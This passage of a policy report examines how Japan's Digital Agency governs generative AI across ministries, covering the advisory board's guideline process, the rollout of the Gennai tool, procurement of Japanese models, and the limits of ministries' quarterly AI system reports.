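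Some members worried about small suppliers. In January Yoshinaga warned against copying the disclosure requirements for models and training data from a separate government code on intellectual property, which was still a draft. She said start-ups might be unable to comply, which would leave ministries with fewer companies to buy from. Kadobayashi asked the agency to clarify which documents were binding and which were only for reference.

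Public comment ran from 18 March to 8 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan* (2026). Torisawa had argued beforehand that public comment alone would not be enough, because few companies develop language models in Japan and written comments might miss their practical concerns. The secretariat agreed to also talk to businesses directly.

According to the Digital Agency's *The 4th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026), all the members approved the revised draft in writing on 30 April and left small corrections to the chair. The agency presented the main points to the ministries on 3 June. The Council's executive board then took up the text in writing on 12 June and adopted it, according to the Digital Agency's *23rd Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2026).

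The process took about nine months, which is quick for a rule that binds every ministry. The board had influence, though the secretariat turned down some requests, such as the companies' request to use outside certificates instead of checks. Businesses had an organised way to give their views from the start, through Naganuma's interviews and direct talks with suppliers. The public had three weeks to send comments.

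### Gennai

The Digital Agency can also influence ministries by giving them Gennai, a tool for chat, drafting, summaries, translation and proofreading. Gennai also includes applications for government work, such as one for researching laws and another for finding past answers to questions in the Diet, Japan's parliament. It had about 30 applications by June 2026. Digital Agency staff may enter class 2 information into Gennai, while other ministries set their own rules.

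The agency began using Gennai internally in May 2025. On 19 December Takaichi issued seven instructions on AI, the first of which was to make thorough use of Gennai. She said that more than 100,000 officials should have access from May 2026. The government provided 4.4 billion yen for Gennai and related work in the 2025 supplementary budget, according to the Digital Agency. A small trial in 19 ministries and agencies started in January 2026. In May the agency opened a large trial to about 180,000 people across all of them, out of roughly 290,000 civil servants in the general service, as Digital Today reported. That month the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the upper house that staff had used Gennai to draft the answer he was giving and then checked the facts, and that he had approved the final text.

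The figure of 180,000 is the number of people who can use Gennai, and far fewer may actually use it. In August 2025, three months after the internal launch, about half of the Digital Agency's staff had never entered a prompt, even though the agency is in charge of promoting AI across the government. The secretariat responded by putting more effort into training for beginners.

The agency's figures for May to July 2025 suggest slightly wider use. In that period, 717 of its staff used the chat function at least once, 378 generated documents and 324 made summaries. The 717 would be about 60% of the roughly 1,200 users. This does not quite match the finding that half had never entered a prompt, and the agency may have counted its staff differently in the two cases. Neither figure shows how many people used Gennai regularly.

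In January, Naganuma asked for a way to monitor how other ministries use Gennai and to measure its effects. The Digital Agency already has a dashboard for its own staff. Extending it to every ministry would let the agency see where people have accounts but no use for them.

Practical help may persuade ministries more than access alone. The agriculture ministry surveyed rice farmers in 2025 and received about 8,000 replies. The Digital Agency used AI to test more than 20 of the ministry's hypotheses against the replies, and estimated that this took three days instead of the two months one official would have needed. For the police, the agency built a prototype that finds social media posts recruiting people for crimes, which cut the number of posts officers had to read to about a third. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国の行政機関におけるAI利活用の信頼性確保に向けて* (2026), the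 agency now also builds prototypes of shared applications with that ministry, which chooses the tasks, reworks the procedures and tests the tools with users.

Gennai also lets the agency influence which models officials use. In late 2025 staff could choose from one Amazon model and two Anthropic models. The agency then invited Japanese developers to apply and, from 15 applications, chose those of NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. Applicants had to take a 50-question test, which they first saw that day, and explain how they dealt with false answers, bias and harmful content. The agency planned to test the models in Gennai from about August 2026 to March 2027 and then pay for the good ones. It hopes that government demand will support Japanese AI and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

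The trial costs the ministries little, but once they pay for Gennai themselves, each ministry's budget will limit how many of its staff can use it. The Digital Agency has planned for up to 280,000 users. A ministry whose staff rarely use Gennai will struggle to justify the expense, so budget requests may be a better measure of Gennai's value than the number of accounts.

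## What the ministries have reported, and what it shows

About once a quarter, each ministry sends the advisory board a list of its generative AI systems. The board's secretariat at the Digital Agency adds up the entries and publishes a summary, leaving out some pages. These summaries are the main public evidence of what CAIOs oversee.

### How a periodic report is made

For each system, a ministry states when use began or will begin, who can use it, whether it is in trial or regular use, and how confidential its data is. The ministry also lists the model, the kind of output and any targets.

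The form lists two general-purpose types of system and two specialised types. With general-purpose type 1, staff enter instructions or upload files. General-purpose type 2 provides fixed instructions or templates. A specialised type 1 system searches the ministry's own data before it answers. For specialised type 2, the ministry trains a model on such data.

This form dates from the second round, and デジタル庁's *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), which summarizes that round, lists the changes. Ministries now choose the type themselves, whereas in the first round the secretariat chose it after reading each description. The agency added questions about targets and about output other than text, and dropped several questions for the simplest tools to save work. It also removed items it considered of little value, including the details of risk cases, so ministries now report only the number of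 cases.

CAIOs must still inform the secretariat of each risk case (an event or warning sign with possibly serious effects), so the agency should receive the details anyway. But a regular request for descriptions of these cases would have given ministries a second chance to mention any they had failed to report at the time.

The figures are old by the time the public sees them. In November 2025, ministries reported their position as of the end of September, and the board received the summary on 13 January 2026, fifteen weeks after the date it described. The next round took ten weeks. According to the Digital Agency's record, the board's April meeting dealt only with the guideline, so the board received no new report until 14 July. In early July, the newest published figures still described December, before other ministries began trying out Gennai.

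### The figures for 2025

The first report went to the board on 18 September 2025. The table compares the next two reports, using the second-round summary and the Digital Agency's slides for March 2026. "Staff systems" are those that officials use. The number 306 appears twice by coincidence.

| | End of September 2025 | End of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All systems reported | 306 | 319 |
| Systems in use | 275 | 282 |
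| Ministries using AI throughout | 17 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Staff systems | 295 | 306 |
| Staff systems with class 2 or personal information | 58 (20%) | 81 (26%) |
| Systems for outside users | 10 | 10 |
| Risk cases | 0 | 0 |

Every ministry had at least one system in use by the end of September. A system in use "throughout" a ministry had been introduced for the whole organisation, but not everyone necessarily used it. In December, 205 of the 306 staff systems served only a single division or a smaller group.

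The agency's slides point to growth in specialised systems, but much of that growth was in systems not yet in use. The number of specialised type 1 systems for staff rose from 32 to 46, while the number in use rose only from 23 to 27. Most specialised systems were also still on trial, whereas most general-purpose tools were in regular use.

The number of systems that handle class 2 or personal information rose from 58 to 81, an increase of about 40% that the agency called slight. One example is a trial tool that turns old interviews and surveys into summary sheets. The material includes names and ages, so the ministry must protect it, and staff judge the output before using it. The agency expected this kind of growth when it dropped the question about data from the high-risk test.

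The Digital Agency published the next summary with the papers for the July 2026 meeting. According to the agency's minutes, that round showed fewer systems at the level of a single division or office.

### Two ways to misread the count

The number of staff systems rose 57%, from 188 in the first round to 295 in the second. The agency changed its definitions between rounds, so the breakdown by type needs some care to interpret.

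| Type of staff system | First round | End of September 2025 | End of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose type 1 | 86 | 215 | 217 |
| General-purpose type 2 | 69 | 31 | 32 |
| Specialised type 1 | 28 | 32 | 46 |
| Specialised type 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Other | None listed | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 188 | 295 | 306 |

The apparent sharp drop in general-purpose type 2 systems came from a change in definition. The old definition covered any use of prompts suited to a particular job, but the new one requires a fixed instruction, template or format, so ministries moved systems to type 1.

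Relabelling cannot explain the higher total, though. Even if all 38 systems that disappeared from type 2 were relabelled as type 1, type 1 still gained another 91. The number of staff systems in use also rose from 145 to 272. The first report listed only 43 systems that had not yet started, so at least 84 of those in use in September were not in that report.

Some of the 84 were probably new. Others may have existed already but not been listed until the form became clearer and asked less about simple tools. The published totals do not distinguish the two groups. The rise therefore suggests the centre knew more about AI in the ministries, but it is weak evidence of how fast use was growing.

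The total rose by only 13 over the next three months, from 306 in September to 319 in December, but the December slides also list 42 systems that ministries had withdrawn. If all 42 were among September's 306, then 264 remained and 55 of December's 319 were new. The list omits one more withdrawn system because its ministry did not state whether it was on trial, and counting it would raise the number of new systems to 56. The number would be lower if ministries had both added and withdrawn some systems between the two reports.

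On the first assumption, about one system in seven disappeared within a quarter. Of these 42 systems, 34 were general-purpose type 1 and 38 served a single division or less. The public slides give no reasons. Ministries may have closed scattered chat tools after buying a better service for everyone, or the tools may not have been worth keeping.

The secretariat told the board in January that it would interview ministries about obstacles, including trials that never led to regular use, according to the Digital Agency's minutes. It should also ask about tools that ministries adopted and later dropped, since 25 of the 42 tools were in regular use.

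The number of systems may become less informative as Gennai spreads, because a ministry that replaces ten small tools with Gennai will report fewer systems even if many more of its staff use AI.

### What a count of zero can mean

The reported total of zero risk cases may be accurate. In December, 225 of the 306 staff systems handled only class 1 information, which needs no confidential treatment. Most were general-purpose tools for tasks such as summarising, translating or drafting, where an official can correct a mistake before it affects anyone.

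The definition also sets a high threshold, so the count could stay at zero no matter how often officials caught invented laws or other false answers in time.

Poor detection is harder to rule out, because somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the AI and report it. According to the Digital Agency's record of the first meeting, Yoshinaga mentioned a child-protection case in Mie Prefecture, where an AI system had produced a figure of 39% for protection, and said it was difficult to judge whether that should have counted as high risk. The case would not appear in these reports, because the system belonged to a local government and the secretariat understood that it used deep learning. But it shows that people can disagree about whether an AI output was wrong even when they know about the case.

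The periodic figures do not include a count of near misses, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Hundreds of small errors caught by staff, with no serious harm, would be reassuring, while no near misses at all in 282 working systems would suggest that people were not looking for them or not reporting them.

The reports give even less information about high-risk uses. The secretariat withheld the page on them in both rounds, though it expects their number, which is small, to grow, according to the Digital Agency's March minutes. Under the 2025 test, all use by outsiders counted as likely high-risk, so if CAIOs applied the test to all ten systems for outside users, there should have been about ten likely high-risk projects among those systems alone.

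Ministries may have good reasons to withhold the details of a sensitive project, but those reasons are much weaker for the total number of high-risk projects. Publishing that number, and perhaps the broad type of work, would show whether CAIOs were using the test without revealing how any system worked.

### Targets and results

The second round was the first to collect targets. One project aimed for 30% reductions in drafting time, reviewing time, the rate of returned drafts, the number of enquiries to the reviewing section and the time spent answering them. The ministry was to check these in December 2025. Another project aimed to halve the time staff spent searching and to find the right answer at least 70% of the time. Some targets were much vaguer, such as being able to make apt comments at international conferences.

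The first of these is a good set of targets because it covers quality as well as speed. The ministry would notice if AI made drafting faster but reviewers had to send back more drafts. The check was planned for December, but the public slides for the end of that month give no result for this project. They also leave out the share of systems that have any target, because the secretariat withheld part of that page.

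The most substantial results so far come from a separate survey of Gennai users, which the agency published on 30 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026), 6,439 officials replied in August and September. Of those who used Gennai at least once a week, 71.7% were satisfied. The survey also found that 54.4% felt they saved at least an hour a week on work where they used it. The agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week, or about 22 minutes per working day.

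These figures are encouraging, but they come from officials' own impressions. The satisfaction rate also covers only regular users, and people who dislike a tool tend not to use it regularly. According to AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), an online summary of the survey, 31.2% of respondents hardly or never used Gennai, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.83 hours by the 180,000 officials who can use it and claim a saving of 330,000 hours a week.

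Saved time may not reduce the workload either. Nabatame told the board in March that at some companies, staff who used to stay until 8 p.m. went home at 5 p.m., but the companies employed as many people as before and the work had not changed. The secretariat replied that it had also seen AI fail to reduce working hours and would welcome management ideas from business.

Getting home earlier is still a benefit, especially for officials who work a lot of overtime. AiSeek reported that officials in the Gennai survey described other benefits too. Some used the saved time to think a problem through or do work they had never got round to. A few took longer than before but aimed for a higher standard. Others worried that colleagues who could not use AI would pass their work to those who could. A ministry that measures only hours will miss all of this, so it also needs to check the quality of the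 work.

### Numbers too coarse to act on

Torisawa made the bluntest criticism of the reports in March, saying the information was so coarse that he could not picture what the government should do next. He suggested collecting at least an outline of each system and its purpose, though he accepted that more detail would mean more work for ministries. The secretariat said it would consider what ministries needed and keep looking at purposes and models in particular.

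Yoshinaga asked whether officials used AI only to gather information or also to make policy, where a false answer from the AI could distort a decision. The secretariat replied that ministries already reported their purposes and that it was working out how to classify them. This should be fairly easy to fix by adding a short list of purposes to the form. Ministries could then answer much of her question without writing long explanations.

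The reporting also lacks a more basic figure, the number of people who actually use the systems. When Torisawa asked about this at the first meeting, the secretariat acknowledged that its user figures counted people who could use a system, and agreed to consider collecting the number of active users.

The Digital Agency must first define an active user, because its figures for its own staff conflict. According to its usage report, about 950 employees used Gennai more than 65,000 times in total between May and July 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that half the staff had never entered a prompt.

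In December, ministries left the question about output blank for 68 of the 319 systems. The exemptions for simple tools may explain some of these blanks, but the agency needs to find out why they were left blank before it adds more questions, which will not automatically produce better data.

### AI that never reaches the list

A ministry can report only the AI uses it knows about. In the AI Governance Association's survey, 64% of about 50 companies said they had missed some of their AI uses.

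The survey provides little direct evidence about ministries. Its sample was small, and the association's members are mostly large companies, which may look harder for gaps than other organisations. A company that overlooked just one minor tool could presumably be counted in the 64%, so the figure does not measure how much AI was missing. Ministries also have their own rules, including procedures that staff must complete before using an outside service with class 1 information.

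But a software update can bring AI into a ministry as easily as into a company. The survey is therefore a good reason to check for omissions, though it cannot be used to estimate how many there are.

The secretariat explained in July that the periodic report focuses on information systems, while each ministry's IT department supervises services that staff use under standard terms. The secretariat believes ministries know what they use, partly because free tools and outside products do appear in the reports. Comparing one ministry's list with its software inventory and network records would be a better test.

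Staff may also use AI without permission, a concern Nabatame raised at the first meeting. Shibayama's answer was to make sure everyone had an approved tool, since they would then have less reason to look elsewhere. Gennai should help with that, although it will not show which tools staff used before.

### Scrutiny from outside

At the first meeting, the secretariat declined to compare ministries by name. The published totals do not identify the seven that had not introduced AI ministry-wide by the end of 2025, so journalists and members of the Diet cannot tell from them which ministries to question about slow progress.

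The totals are also easy to misread. In the second round, every ministry was using generative AI, about 90% of the reported systems were already in use, and 10% of those working systems were specialised. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026), a news summary of the round, gave both percentages as shares of government agencies. This implies that a few ministries had no AI and that only a handful had specialised systems, which the agency's totals don't support.

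The public could learn more about ministries' use of AI through information requests. In January Yuasa asked who would handle requests about Gennai. The secretariat expected the department that held the data to respond. Yuasa wanted ministries to follow a common practice. Without one, a ministry could release its records of AI use while another refused the same request.
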